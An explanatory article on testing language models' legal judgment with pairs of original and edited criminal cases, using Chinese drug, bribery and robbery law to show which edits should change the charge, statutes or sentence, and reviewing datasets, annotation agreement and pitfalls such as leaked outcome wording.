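# Testing AI legal judgment with pairs of original and edited cases

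## What is a paired case test of legal judgment?

A paired case test checks whether a language model's answer to a legal case depends on the legally relevant facts. (A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one.) The tester takes a case, the *original case*, and writes a copy with one or more edits, the *edited case*. Before running the model, the tester records whether the edits change the correct outcome. The tester then gives the model each version separately, with the same instructions, and compares the answers.

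In machine learning, a "label" is the correct answer attached to a test item. In a criminal case, this answer, or *gold outcome*, has several parts: the verdict or charge, the statutes that apply, and the sentence or sentencing range. A *label-preserving edit* changes something without legal weight, such as wording or the defendant's schooling, so the correct outcome stays the same. A *label-changing edit* alters a legally decisive fact, so at least one part of the correct outcome must change too. Papers on the subject often call the edited case "perturbed" or "counterfactual".

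### From facts to charge, statutes and sentence

In most of these tests, the model performs *legal judgment prediction*. It is given a description of the facts, usually the passage of a judgment in which the court sets out what happened, and predicts the charge, the statutes and the sentence. The standard Chinese dataset, CAIL2018, has 2.6 million cases for predicting all three together, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues. Comparable collections elsewhere are much smaller. The survey lists 85,000 cases from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and 11,500 from the European Court of Human Rights. Much of the research uses Chinese criminal law, partly because Chinese courts publish so many judgments. They put 19.2 million online in 2020 and about 11 million in 2025, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), a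 report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

For a real case, the gold outcome is normally the court's decision. "Prediction" is a slightly awkward name for the task, because forecasting a court's decision is the same as applying the law correctly only if the court got it right. The difference matters once someone edits the facts. No court has decided the edited case, so its gold outcome must come from the original judgment (if the edit is irrelevant) or from a fresh reading of the statute.

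Courts already use language models, though mostly for tasks other than deciding the verdict. Yicai reports that the courts in Shenzhen, in southern China, began using an AI-assisted trial system on 28 June 2024 and have since used it in more than 600,000 cases. The system first handled civil and commercial cases and now also handles criminal and administrative ones. It summarises the facts from the file, identifies the points in dispute and suggests questions for the hearing. Its main job is drafting. After the judge reaches a preliminary decision, the model drafts the reasoning for it and the judge revises the draft. The Supreme People's Court has brought the system into its national case platform, with a trial run in 23 courts before a general rollout, and its rules forbid AI to decide in a judge's place. A test in which a model gives a verdict therefore covers a task that Shenzhen's judges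 are supposed to do themselves. The test is still relevant to their work, because a model that overlooks a decisive fact could also write fluent reasons for a wrong decision. Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the project from its early days, worries that tidy arguments for a judge's preliminary view will reinforce the judge's mistakes, but says there is not yet enough evidence to confirm this.

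### Why accuracy on separate cases is not enough

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right. Two models can have the same accuracy even if one used the legally relevant facts and the other used details that often appear alongside those facts.

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 drug-selling cases, the seller knew what he was selling in 990. A model that convicts whenever the text mentions a sale and a drug would be 99 percent accurate without ever checking whether the seller knew, even though the crime requires that knowledge. This kind of imbalance is realistic because Chinese courts acquit very few defendants. A dataset of their judgments therefore contains few cases in which a required condition of the offence is missing, and a model loses very little accuracy by never checking for it.

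Hu and colleagues point out that a legally correct answer can rest on invalid reasoning. They also warn that LexEval, a large Chinese benchmark, may be contaminated, because much of it comes from public sources that could have been in a model's training data. A model that has memorised a judgment can reproduce the right sentence without any legal reasoning. Asking the model for its reasons is only a partial check, because the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its verdict. Changing a decisive fact in the case is a stronger check, because it makes the memorised answer wrong.

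The two cases in a pair are identical except for the edit, so if the model's answer changes, the cause is either the edit or randomness in the model's output. Submitting the same case several times shows roughly how large that randomness is. Two real cases never match this closely. They differ in the defendant, the evidence, the judge and many other details, any of which could usually be used to explain a difference in sentence.

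The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the principle of treating like cases alike is empty until one knows which likenesses and differences count. The designers of a paired test decide this in advance, for one difference at a time. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses both halves of the principle as its standard, so similar cases should get the same outcome and different cases should get different outcomes for reasons grounded in law. Label-preserving edits test the first half, and label-changing edits test the second. A model could easily pass the first half alone by giving every defendant three years, or the second alone by changing its answer after every edit.

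### A sale of 2 grams, with four edits

A small drug case shows how this works. In the original case, an adult man with no criminal record sells 2 grams of methamphetamine to another adult. He knows what is in the packet. The police arrest him at home, and he admits nothing. He left school after the ninth grade.

The relevant law is Article 347 of the National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*, in the English text as amended to December 2020. The table gives the gold outcome for the original case and for four edited cases, each of which differs from the original in one respect.

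| Version of the case | Kind of edit | Charge | Decisive articles | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 2 grams sold | none | Drug trafficking | 347 | Up to 3 years in prison, short-term custody or non-custodial correction, plus a fine |
| He has a university degree | Label-preserving | Same | Same | Same |
| He sells 12 grams | Label-changing | Same | 347, higher range | 7 years in prison or more, plus a fine |
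| He surrenders and confesses | Label-changing | Same | 347 and 67 | Same or lower |
| He did not know the packet held drugs | Label-changing | Not established | none | none |

The table lists only the statutes that the edits affect. Real judgments cite more. The average case in LeCaRDv2, a collection of 55,192 Chinese cases that Chen and colleagues use, has about four and a half applicable statutes.

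Article 61 bases punishment on the facts of the crime, its nature and circumstances, and the gravity of the harm to society, and Article 4 requires equal treatment in applying the law. Neither gives a court a reason to sentence a graduate differently for the same sale. Chen and colleagues accordingly list education among the *extra-legal factors*, the features of the people or the procedure that should not affect the outcome. Wealth is also on their list, but under sentencing guidance that China's top court and top prosecutors issued in 2021, courts should consider a defendant's ability to pay when they set a fine, as Luo (2021) reported for Xinhua. Article 347 adds a fine to the punishment for selling 2 grams, so an edit to the man's wealth should leave the prison term unchanged but might properly change the fine.

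Changing the weight from 2 grams to 12 changes the sentencing range but not the charge, because Article 347 makes selling drugs a crime whatever the quantity. For methamphetamine, the article has one range below 10 grams, another from 10 grams to just under 50, and a third from 50 grams upward, where the penalty is 15 years, life imprisonment or death. The ordinary maximum below 10 grams is three years and the minimum in the next range is seven, so a model that gives the man three years in both versions has made a definite legal error, whatever sentence one considers fair. Serious circumstances raise the range below 10 grams to between three and seven years, so the original case excludes them. The edit doesn't need to mention the drug's purity, because Article 357 counts only the verified weight.

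An edit from 2 grams to 4 would be a much weaker test because both amounts fall in the lowest range. According to Luo, the 2021 guidance has courts add to the punishment as the quantity grows, so the sentence might rise a little, but a tester could only guess by how much.

Article 67 defines voluntary surrender as giving oneself up and truthfully confessing, so the edited case must include both acts. A confession after arrest falls under a different paragraph of the article, which provides a narrower benefit. With both acts in the text, Article 67 belongs in the list of statutes, and a model that omits it has made a mistake.

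The effect on the sentence is less certain, because the article allows a court to reduce the punishment but doesn't require it. The reduction can be a lighter punishment, which stays within the statutory range, or a mitigated one, which goes below it. The man with 2 grams already faces the lowest range, so a reduction will mostly fall within it, although a court may waive punishment altogether if it considers the crime relatively minor. For a man with 12 grams, mitigation could bring the term under seven years. Courts have some reason to hold back, because under the 2021 guidance they should apply strict standards to leniency in drug cases, as reported in Xinhua's *China tightens use of lenient sentencing for severe crimes* (2021). An unchanged sentence in this pair therefore doesn't prove an error, but a higher one would, since surrender is never a reason to punish more.

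Every offence has *elements*, conditions that must all hold before a court can convict. One element of the offence in Article 347 is that the seller knows what he is selling. The article does not state this, but it follows from the general part of the National People's Congress text. Under Article 14, a crime is intentional only if the person clearly knows that the act will have harmful consequences and wants them or is willing to allow them. Under Article 15, carelessness is criminal only where the law provides for it, and Article 347 does not. A man who honestly believed the packet contained tea has therefore not committed this offence, even if he should have been more suspicious.

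The correct verdict depends on how this edit is worded. The charge fails if the edit states as fact, "He did not know that the packet held drugs." If it says only, "He told the police that he did not know," a court may disbelieve him, and a model that still convicts may well be right.

Scoring each part of these answers separately is more informative than giving a single mark. Chen and colleagues compare the verdict, the set of statutes and, where available, the sentence. They score general provisions that apply across offences, such as Article 67, separately from specific ones, such as Article 347. In the surrender pair, a model could get the charge and the specific provision right in both cases and still overlook the only fact that changed.

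### Where the method comes from

Lawyers have long tested rules by changing the facts. Teachers who use the case method, which Christopher Columbus Langdell introduced at Harvard Law School in 1870, ask students whether a decision would stand if, for example, the buyer had been a child or the contract had been oral. Judges ask lawyers similar questions to find the limits of an argument. In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built part of this practice into HYPO, a computer program that generated arguments about trade-secret disputes by comparing them with past cases. It could also create hypothetical variants that were stronger or weaker for one side.

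Software engineers started using pairs to address a different problem, which is that often nobody knows the right output for a given input. In 1998 Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues proposed *metamorphic testing*, which checks how outputs relate to each other instead of whether each one is correct. For example, the sine of an angle equals the sine of 180 degrees minus that angle, so a program that returns different values for the two has a bug, whatever the true value is. The university-degree pair works the same way. If a model gives the two men different sentences, the tester can tell that at least one sentence is wrong without knowing the correct one. Matching sentences prove much less, because both may be wrong in the same way.

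The use of paired cases to test fairness owes much to *Counterfactual Fairness*, a 2017 paper by Matt Kusner and colleagues. It defines a prediction about a person as fair if the prediction would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Belonging to another group might also have changed the person's schooling, job and neighbourhood, so Kusner and colleagues use an explicit causal model to work out which of these would differ. A paired case test usually edits only the demographic attribute, so it detects a response to the attribute as written but can miss unfairness that works through the person's job or neighbourhood.

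Two papers from 2020 brought both kinds of edit into the testing of language software. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method that includes invariance tests, where an edit should not change the output, and directional tests, where an edit should change the output in a particular direction. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed *contrast sets*, which experts create by making small changes to existing test items, typically so that the correct answer changes. They created contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored markedly lower on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25 percent. The models' high accuracy on the original items had partly reflected patterns peculiar to those datasets.

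Legal researchers have since built much larger collections. Hu and colleagues describe JudiFair, a fairness benchmark with 177,100 case instances derived from 1,100 Chinese judicial documents by altering one attribute at a time. Chen and colleagues cover both kinds of edit with a set of 8,000 constructed criminal cases. These cases average about 135 Chinese characters, compared with 889 for the fact descriptions in LeCaRDv2, so a decisive fact is probably easier to notice in them.

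## Which edits should change the outcome?

If the tester misjudges what an edit does to the correct outcome, the test can count a correct answer as an error. Chen and colleagues sort edits into nine kinds: five that should leave the outcome unchanged and four that should change it. The scheme loosely follows the legal syllogism, in which a court applies a rule (the major premise) to the facts (the minor premise) to reach a conclusion. The table gives an example of each kind, most involving the sale of 2 grams of methamphetamine.

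| What the edit touches | Example | Should the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra-legal factors | The seller's official household registration is in another province | No |
| Wording | The account starts with the arrest and then goes back to the sale | No |
| Inapplicable legal references | A note cites Article 348, which covers possessing drugs | No |
| Immaterial facts | The packet is blue instead of white | No |
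| Pressure on the conclusion | A last line says that the public expects ten years | No |
| Elements of the offence | He keeps the 2 grams for his own use and sells nothing | Yes |
| Mental state | He believes that the packet holds tea | Yes |
| Exceptions and sentencing conditions | He plays a secondary part in a sale that a friend organised | Yes |
| Boundary between similar statutes | A pharmacist gives an addict a controlled drug for nothing instead of selling it | Yes |

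The pharmacist example relies on Article 355, which covers people whose work gives them lawful access to controlled drugs. A pharmacist who supplies an addict without seeking a profit faces at most three years in prison, or three to seven in serious circumstances. If the pharmacist does it for profit, the case falls under Article 347, on trafficking, according to the National People's Congress text.

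Even rewording a case can change its legal meaning, because synonyms in everyday language can differ in law. In Quebec, a bicycle is a "vehicle" but not an "automobile", as Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) point out in *JUDGEBERT*. Similarly, in the drug case, changing "the police arrest him at home" to "he goes to the station with the police" would make the arrest look more like voluntary surrender, so the edit would no longer change only the wording.

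The category of exceptions and sentencing conditions mixes two different effects. Chen and colleagues include both self-defence and surrender in it, although self-defence can remove liability and surrender only affects the punishment. Even self-defence doesn't always defeat the charge. Under Article 20 of the National People's Congress text, a person who obviously exceeds the necessary limit and causes major harm remains liable, but the court must mitigate the punishment or waive it.

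In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by including only edits that defeat the charge. Their dataset, CAIL-MC, has 11,478 pairs covering 261 Chinese charges. Each edit removes an element of the offence, supplies a justification such as self-defence, or shows that the defendant cannot bear criminal responsibility, for example because of mental illness. This makes the labels simpler but leaves out every edit that affects only the defendant's sentence.

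### One edit, several labels

Most edits may change one part of the outcome without changing the others, so a yes-or-no answer isn't enough. The next table shows this for the 2-gram sale.

| Edit | Charge | Articles | Prison or custody | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered in another province | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| He has a million yuan in savings | Same | Same | Same | Same or higher |
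| He sells 12 grams | Same | Same article, higher range | 7 years or more | Required, amount open |
| The buyer is 17 | Same | Same | Higher | Required, amount open |
| The seller is 17 | Same | Adds 17 | Lower | Amount open |
| He plays a secondary part | Same | Adds 27 | Lower or none | Lower or none |
| He sells nothing | Not established | None | None | None |

The two edits to age have opposite effects on the sentence. Article 17 requires a lighter or mitigated punishment for an offender under 18, while the 2021 sentencing guidance has courts add to the punishment for selling drugs to a minor, as Luo reported. The edit to the offender's role leaves the charge unchanged, adds a statute and lowers the sentence.

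Chen and colleagues record which statutes apply before and after each edit, and whether the set should change. Their examples list statutes by article number. On that measure, the edit from 2 grams to 12 counts as no change, even though it moves the case into a higher sentencing range. The edits to the man's savings and the buyer's age also count as no change. In one breakdown of their results, Chen and colleagues mark only half of the 18 edits to amounts as changing the statutes.

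Combining edits also makes it harder to tell which ones a model noticed. One record in the dataset adds an intermediary, a benefit and a surrender to a bribery case and marks the label as changed, because Article 67, on surrender, now applies. The surrender alone accounts for that change, so a model could overlook the other two edits and still list the right statutes.

### The same fact in a different offence

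A fact can be irrelevant to one offence but part of the definition of another. If a man steals a bicycle from the street, it makes no difference whether he is a farmer or a factory worker. In bribery cases, however, occupation matters because Article 385 punishes state functionaries who take bribes, while Article 163 covers employees of companies. Changing a county official to a purchasing manager therefore changes the applicable article, and changing the official to a farmer may rule out a bribery charge. Occupation can also matter in drug cases, as in the pharmacist example. After conviction, Article 37a lets a court ban people who exploited their occupation to commit a crime from that line of work for three to five years.

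JudiFair, the Chinese fairness benchmark, deals with this by excluding certain offences when it tests certain factors. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, does not test occupation or education in "duty crimes", offences such as bribery and embezzlement that officials commit in their work. Excluding education seems doubtful, since an official's schooling isn't an element of bribery. But an unnecessary exclusion only removes some test cases, which is a less serious error than counting a lawful difference in sentence as bias.

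The place of the crime can also change the sentence. Under Article 263, robbery ordinarily brings three to ten years in prison. The National People's Congress text raises the minimum to ten years if the robber commits the crime on public transport or breaks into a home. A tester who treated the location as background and moved a robbery from a street to a bus would therefore change the sentencing range.

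Changing a defendant's age should change the outcome only at a few thresholds. Changing a drug seller's age from 30 to 40 shouldn't affect the outcome, but changing it from 18 to 17 requires a lighter sentence. Changing it from 16 to 15 leaves the seller liable, because drug trafficking is on the short list of crimes for which Article 17 holds 14- and 15-year-olds responsible. Theft isn't on that list, so the same edit would free a thief from criminal liability. But a 15-year-old who took the property by threatening the owner with a knife would be liable, because the crime would then be robbery, which is on the list.

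Wang and colleagues therefore instruct the model that writes their edited cases to fit the defendant's age to the charge. Hu and colleagues instead avoid the thresholds by using only ages from 18 to 74 for defendants and excluding cases with a defendant under 18 or above 75.

Which facts are relevant also differs between countries. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Common assault* (2021), a sentencing guideline, treats common assault on an emergency worker as a separate offence from ordinary common assault. It also gives a maximum of six months in custody for the ordinary offence and two years if the assault is racially or religiously aggravated. So editing a victim's ethnicity there should not change the outcome by itself, but it might if the text already contains a racist insult.

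### Remorse, money and earlier conduct

Some factors, such as remorse, are hard to label even after one has read the statute. Remorse can't affect whether the man sold the drugs, but Article 72 makes repentance a condition of probation, which is available for prison terms of up to three years. An edit that adds remorse to the 2-gram case could therefore keep him out of prison without changing the charge or the length of the term.

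Whether an edit about repentance should change the outcome depends largely on its wording. "He has shown repentance" states that the condition is met, whereas "he wept in court" leaves a judge to decide whether he was sincere. Chinese courts also find this difficult. The Supreme People's Court considers how to tell whether a convict is repentant the key issue in parole and sentence-reduction hearings, according to Xinhua's *China releases guidelines to improve sentence reduction, parole hearings* (2021). Chen and colleagues class emotionally loaded framing as irrelevant pressure, so a tearful apology could plausibly count as either that or evidence of repentance.

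The effect of compensation on the sentence depends on the offence. China's criminal law has several provisions that reduce punishment for making good the harm, but Zhang Zhigang (2023), in *我国刑法中的积极悔罪条款*, describes them as scattered across individual offences, with no common definition and no room for extension by analogy. One of them, Article 176(3), covers people who illegally take deposits from the public. If an edit has the organiser of such a scheme repay the depositors before prosecution, the annotator can cite that paragraph, which allows a lighter sentence. No equivalent paragraph covers a pickpocket who returns the money, but the sentence may still be reduced because, under the 2021 guidance, courts should consider discretionary circumstances as well as statutory ones.

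It is harder to say which edits should change the outcome when the victim's family does not forgive the defendant. In 2012 the Supreme People's Court published the Li Fei case, a murder that grew out of a relationship, as a guiding case for lower courts. Li's relatives had paid the victim's family 40,000 yuan and helped the police catch him, but the family did not forgive him. The Supreme People's Court declined to approve his death sentence, and on retrial he received a suspended death sentence with limits on later reduction. Fu Liqing defends this and a similar decision against other scholars' criticism in *案例指导制度与故意杀人罪的死刑裁量*. If an edit deleted the payment, we could not infer the new sentence from the court's decision, because the help with the arrest also counted and the outcome doesn't show how much weight each had.

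A defendant's wealth affects the fine, though the 2021 guidance is clearer about this than the statute. Article 52 bases a fine on the circumstances of the crime, and Article 53 lets a court reduce or cancel it for someone who truly has difficulty paying. Courts that weigh ability to pay have little guidance on how to calculate the fine. Peng Yali's *量刑指导意见的司法实践与重构*, an empirical study of theft sentencing, found that the sentencing guidelines cover fines in too little detail. JudiFair excludes no offences when testing the effect of wealth. That is defensible for its main measure of bias, which uses months in prison, but it would be wrong for fines.

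Earlier conduct can be either irrelevant or decisive, and Chen and colleagues list it on both sides, as "prior unrelated behavior" and as recidivism. Article 65 defines recidivism fairly exactly. A recidivist is someone who was sentenced to prison or worse and who, within five years of finishing that sentence, commits another crime serious enough for prison. Negligent crimes and crimes committed before the age of 18 don't count. In drug cases, Article 356 also increases the punishment for people with an earlier drug conviction, with no five-year limit. Adding a theft conviction from eight years ago to a drug case should therefore not change which statutes apply, but adding a drug trafficking conviction from the same year should.

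An example in Chen and colleagues' paper shows how easy it is to get this wrong. In a real judgment from Nanchang, also about 2 grams of methamphetamine, the defendant's record consisted of administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, and he confessed after his arrest. The language models that extracted the facts recorded the detentions as convictions and the arrest as a surrender. The system's logic checker then confirmed that Article 65 applied, although nothing in the case description supports it. It also confirmed Article 67. That article does apply, but under its paragraph on confession after arrest, not because of a surrender. A score based on article numbers would catch the error on Article 65 but miss the wrong reason for applying Article 67.

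### What to record when the law leaves a choice

An annotator who has to give the correct sentence as an exact number of months will often be making the number up. Zhou Guangquan (2020) argues in *量刑的实践及其未来走向* that deserved punishment is a range, and doubts that prosecutors can sensibly recommend exact terms. The same doubt applies to using an exact term as the gold outcome.

Where sentencing rules give a range, the label can be that range instead. According to the Zhengzhou Evening News (2014), Henan province's 2014 sentencing rules for intentional injury added three to six months for each further victim with a light injury and one to two years for each with a serious injury. If an edit adds a second lightly injured victim, the annotator can record an increase of three to six months before any other adjustments. A tester today would need to use the current version of the rules, but the label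 would take the same form.

Where the law gives no figures, its verbs often indicate which way an edit should move the punishment. Under Article 27, an accomplice *shall* receive a lighter or mitigated punishment or none, so the label is "lower". Surrender gets only "same or lower", because Article 67 uses *may*. For offenders aged 75 or over, Article 17a uses *may* for intentional crimes and *shall* for negligent ones. The same edit to age therefore gets "same or lower" in a drug case and "lower" in a case of negligent killing.

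The direction of a change in sentence also depends less on who does the sentencing than the exact term does. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments on five common offences and found that the identity of the judge explained 5 to 11 percent of the differences in sentence. A model that is consistently a little harsher than the court would fail a comparison with the court's exact term, but it could still pass a test of direction because the same model sentences both cases in the pair.

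The remaining edits are those on which competent lawyers disagree about the law itself. Zhou argues that the facts of the offence should set a maximum punishment and that facts about the offender should only adjust the punishment below that maximum. Chinese courts, by Zhou's account, let the term keep rising as aggravating factors accumulate. If an edit adds a third aggravating fact about the offender, an annotator who follows Zhou and one who follows the courts could label it differently. The label for such an edit should be "contested", with both answers and the reason for each. The tester can then report the model's answer without counting it as right or wrong.

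### How often lawyers agree

Wang and colleagues had eight master's students in criminal law review 12,564 draft pairs. Two students read each pair and independently decided whether to keep it. A main question was whether the edit really defeated the charge. The two students agreed on 11,072 pairs, or 88 percent, and a law professor decided the rest.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers approved most of the pairs, and two people who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The two can have agreed to reject at most 1,086 pairs, the number finally discarded, so kappa over the whole set was no higher than about 0.54. The questions were also comparatively easy, since the drafts had already passed an automated check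 and the edits were meant to defeat the charge outright. Agreement on whether an edit should lower a sentence would probably be worse.

For a smaller set in the same dataset, two reviewers judged whether a case with some of its evidence removed still supported the charge. They agreed on 194 of 200 items from one collection but only 65 of 80 from another, so agreement depends a good deal on the material. Hu and colleagues had three legal experts label the JudiFair cases and settled disagreements by discussion and a vote. This produces a single label but hides how often the experts disagreed.

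Agreement between annotators varies widely on other legal tasks. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) reports one of the better results, a kappa of 0.65 on whether a court's reasoning was formalistic. It also notes that many legal annotation studies use only one annotator or don't report agreement. Beauchemin and colleagues found much lower agreement when they asked five law students to rate, from 1 to 10, how well simplified insurance clauses kept their legal meaning. The students agreed 26 percent of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.10. A ten-point scale makes exact agreement difficult, and the students saw each clause without the rest of the contract. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a paraphrase preserves the label unless a lawyer has checked it.

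More experienced lawyers don't necessarily agree with one another more. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), senior lawyers looking for issues in contracts were slightly less consistent with one another than junior lawyers were (0.72 against 0.77 on Cronbach's alpha, which isn't comparable with kappa). *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), on European human rights cases, suggests one reason lawyers disagree, which is that experts who picked out the same relevant facts could still interpret them differently and predict different outcomes. More detailed facts also made the task harder, so lawyers may agree more readily on short constructed cases than on full judgments.

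When the reviewing lawyers disagree about whether an edit should change the outcome, an arbiter can decide the label, but the ruling doesn't make the law any clearer. If the dataset also keeps the lawyers' original answers, a tester can score the model separately on the pairs they agreed on and check whether its apparent errors are concentrated in the disputed pairs.

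## How is the edited case written and checked?

Even when a tester knows how an edit should affect the outcome, the new text may convey more or less than the tester meant. The table compares five ways to produce that text.

| Method | Realism | Scale | Certainty of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a recorded attribute | High, since the rest is a real case | Very large | High, if the attribute has no legal weight for that offence |
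| Apply rules to a template | Low | Large | High for one edit at a time |
| Have a language model rewrite the facts | Fairly high | Large | Low until lawyers have checked it |
| Generate the text from formal facts | Low to moderate | Almost unlimited | Very high, for rules a program can apply |
| Have lawyers write it | High | Small | High, where lawyers agree on the law |

The simplest method is to replace a recorded attribute. To build JudiFair, for example, Hu and colleagues located the sentences that state a given attribute and varied it there. This works well for a defendant's schooling or household registration but badly for most decisive facts, because they rarely appear in just one sentence. If a judgment says that a seller weighed the methamphetamine and haggled over its purity, changing "he knew" to "he did not know" makes the judgment contradict itself.

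Templates avoid such contradictions because the tester controls the whole text. Chen and colleagues built each of their 8,000 pairs from a template for a type of case, such as bribery or a traffic accident, and applied named rules to it, such as one that adds a surrender. Each rule has a known legal effect, which determines the new label. But the cases are short and simple, with 1.65 applicable statutes on average, a little over a third of the figure for the real judgments in LeCaRDv2.

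A language model can fit an edit to the details of a real case thousands of times at little cost, but it may also change something else. Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) rejected unchecked model-written text in *OpenExempt* because models often introduce small ambiguities or accidentally alter material facts.

OpenExempt instead starts from formal facts, a structured record that a program can read. It covers US bankruptcy law, which lets debtors keep some property from their creditors, up to fixed dollar limits. The program picks a debtor, a history of residence and several assets from a hand-labelled set of more than 500. It turns these into prose and computes the correct answer from an encoded version of the statutes. The prose comes from templates, which the team made from phrasings that language models proposed and a legal professional approved. The benchmark has 9,765 tasks, and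 anyone can generate more. The program can also add facts without legal effect, such as a trip that doesn't change where the debtor lives, which makes a label-preserving edit with a known answer.

In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to existing cases. They used SARA, a hand-made set of 376 questions on US tax law in which each case exists both as text and as a short logic program. They changed the figures in a case by up to 30 percent in both versions, then reran the program to get the new answer, so no lawyer had to work out the new tax.

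This certainty is possible only for a narrower kind of law. Kordjamshidi and colleagues edited only numbers in the cases whose answers they recomputed. Servantez and colleagues left out provisions that depend on judgment, such as exemptions for property that is "reasonably necessary". A program could compute the effect of changing 2 grams of methamphetamine to 12, but it couldn't decide whether a defendant who wept in court had repented. The computed answer can also be wrong if the formal facts don't match the text. In the Nanchang drug case, the logic checker's inference was valid, but it relied on a conviction that the defendant didn't have.

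Lawyers can write edits that require judgment, and they are more likely to notice when a change has a second legal effect, but hiring them is expensive. If each pair took half an hour, which is a guess and probably too low, one lawyer would need almost three years of full-time work to produce a set as large as CAIL-MC. Other fields have often used cheaper labour for hand-written edits. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) lists crowd workers as the writers of several early datasets. Crowd workers can turn a positive film review into a negative one, but they probably can't tell surrender from confession after arrest.

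### From 20,055 cases to 11,478 pairs

CAIL-MC, the dataset by Wang and colleagues, combines model-written edits with a full review by people trained in law. The cases come from CAIL2018, the large Chinese collection. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates and damaged records and kept cases with an identifiable charge and reasonably complete facts, which left 20,055 candidates.

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash then cleaned each case by removing wording that revealed the outcome, along with lists of evidence, procedural history and sentencing information. It kept the people, acts, amounts, results and states of mind. It also listed the facts that a later edit must not contradict, such as a stated age or the number of criminal acts.

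Cleaning matters because courts write up the facts after they have decided the case, so the wording can give away the result. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the effect in 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Of the 5,000 three-word phrases in their vocabulary, they identified 200 that plausibly gave away the result, such as "respondents failed to". A simple model that saw only those 200 phrases predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who read the case summaries. In a pair, a leftover phrase such as "illegally sold" would push the model towards conviction in both versions, including the one where the seller thought the packet held tea.

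Removing every such phrase is hard. When a law professor and a PhD candidate independently judged 30 of the phrases, they agreed on 73 percent, and the language model's earlier sorting matched the professor's judgments on only 53 percent. They were judging fragments without context, which is harder than cleaning a full text, but some outcome wording has probably still survived in CAIL-MC. Watson and colleagues also found that a model retrained without the 200 phrases lost very little accuracy, so cleaning need not destroy the useful information.

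The next step was to choose which legal condition to alter. DeepSeek treated the three kinds of edit described earlier as three levels of criminal liability: the elements of the offence, unlawfulness (which self-defence or necessity removes) and culpability. An unavoidable mistake about whether the act was illegal falls under culpability, but if a seller doesn't know that the packet holds drugs, an element of the offence is missing.

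The model rated each possible edit from 0 (clearly unreasonable) to 3 (a natural fit that needs only a small change). Edits that remove an element are usually the easiest to write, so Wang and colleagues tried edits to unlawfulness and culpability first to stop easy edits from filling the dataset. In the final set, 35.7 percent of pairs alter an element, 17.8 percent concern unlawfulness and 46.5 percent concern culpability. This mix covers rare defences well, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is very different from the mix of cases in a criminal court. An overall score on CAIL-MC therefore depends heavily on how a model handles insanity, childhood and mistakes of law.

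DeepSeek then rewrote the facts under instructions to keep the same case and add no unrelated people, places or events. If the defendant had sold drugs on three occasions, the edit had to cover all three. An attack that justified self-defence had to be under way when the defendant acted. The new text could not contain conclusions such as "not guilty".

The same model reviewed each draft against eleven criteria, including whether the new facts defeated the charge, whether the text contradicted itself, and whether the addition read like a stock paragraph added at the end. A draft that failed went back for rewriting with the reviewer's comments, for at most two rounds. If an edit based on unlawfulness or culpability still failed, the process started again with an edit based on a missing element. After this stage 12,564 pairs remained, so at least 7,491 of the original cases had dropped out.

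The last step was the review by law students and a professor described earlier. The students rejected a pair if, for example, another remaining criminal act supported the charge on its own, or if the edit worked only together with a second defence. This stage removed 1,086 pairs and left 11,478.

Automated steps removed about seven times as many candidates as people did, which saved much expert time. But the model that wrote the drafts also screened them, and it may have missed the kinds of error it tends to make. The students who checked the drafts saw the original case, the edited case and the defence that the edit was supposed to establish, and a reader who knows that a passage is meant to show self-defence may accept it too readily. A stricter check would mix edited cases with unedited ones, show other lawyers only each case and the charge, and ask for a verdict.

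The labels record only whether the facts establish one named charge, not whether the defendant is guilty or innocent overall. If an edit removes the force from a robbery, the robbery charge fails, but the defendant may still be guilty of theft. A tester who reuses these pairs has to ask about the named charge, because a model that answers "guilty of theft" to an open question could be right.

### What can spoil a pair

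Even with correct labels, a pair can let a model succeed or fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the law.

Making several edits to one case is the easiest problem to avoid, but it is common in the set by Chen and colleagues. One breakdown of their results covers 29 records with "noise" edits and 65 with changes of expression. Neither kind of edit should affect which statutes apply, but according to the labels, the statutes change in 55 percent of the "noise" records and 42 percent of the expression records. Those records probably also contain a decisive edit, like the bribery record that combines three edits. A score for "noise" would then partly measure how a model handles other kinds of edits.

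Added length can also reveal the answer. Describing an attack and a defence usually takes more words than describing a blow, so edited cases in which the charge fails may tend to be longer than the originals. A model trained on such pairs could learn to acquit when the text is long. Wang and colleagues guarded against the reverse problem, in which a model treats every short description as weak evidence, in a separate part of CAIL-MC. They removed evidence from 270 cases. One shortened version of each case keeps enough facts to support the charge, and another, of similar length where possible, lacks a necessary fact. A model with this problem will get the first version wrong.

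Stock phrases are harder to keep out of the edited cases. CAIL-MC excludes the obvious ones by banning "not guilty", and its instructions call for facts that fit the case. But for mental incapacity, the instructions also require the text to state that a forensic psychiatric evaluation took place. A model could learn to reject the charge whenever those words appear, regardless of what the evaluation found. Adding some cases in which the evaluation found the defendant fully responsible would show whether a model does this.

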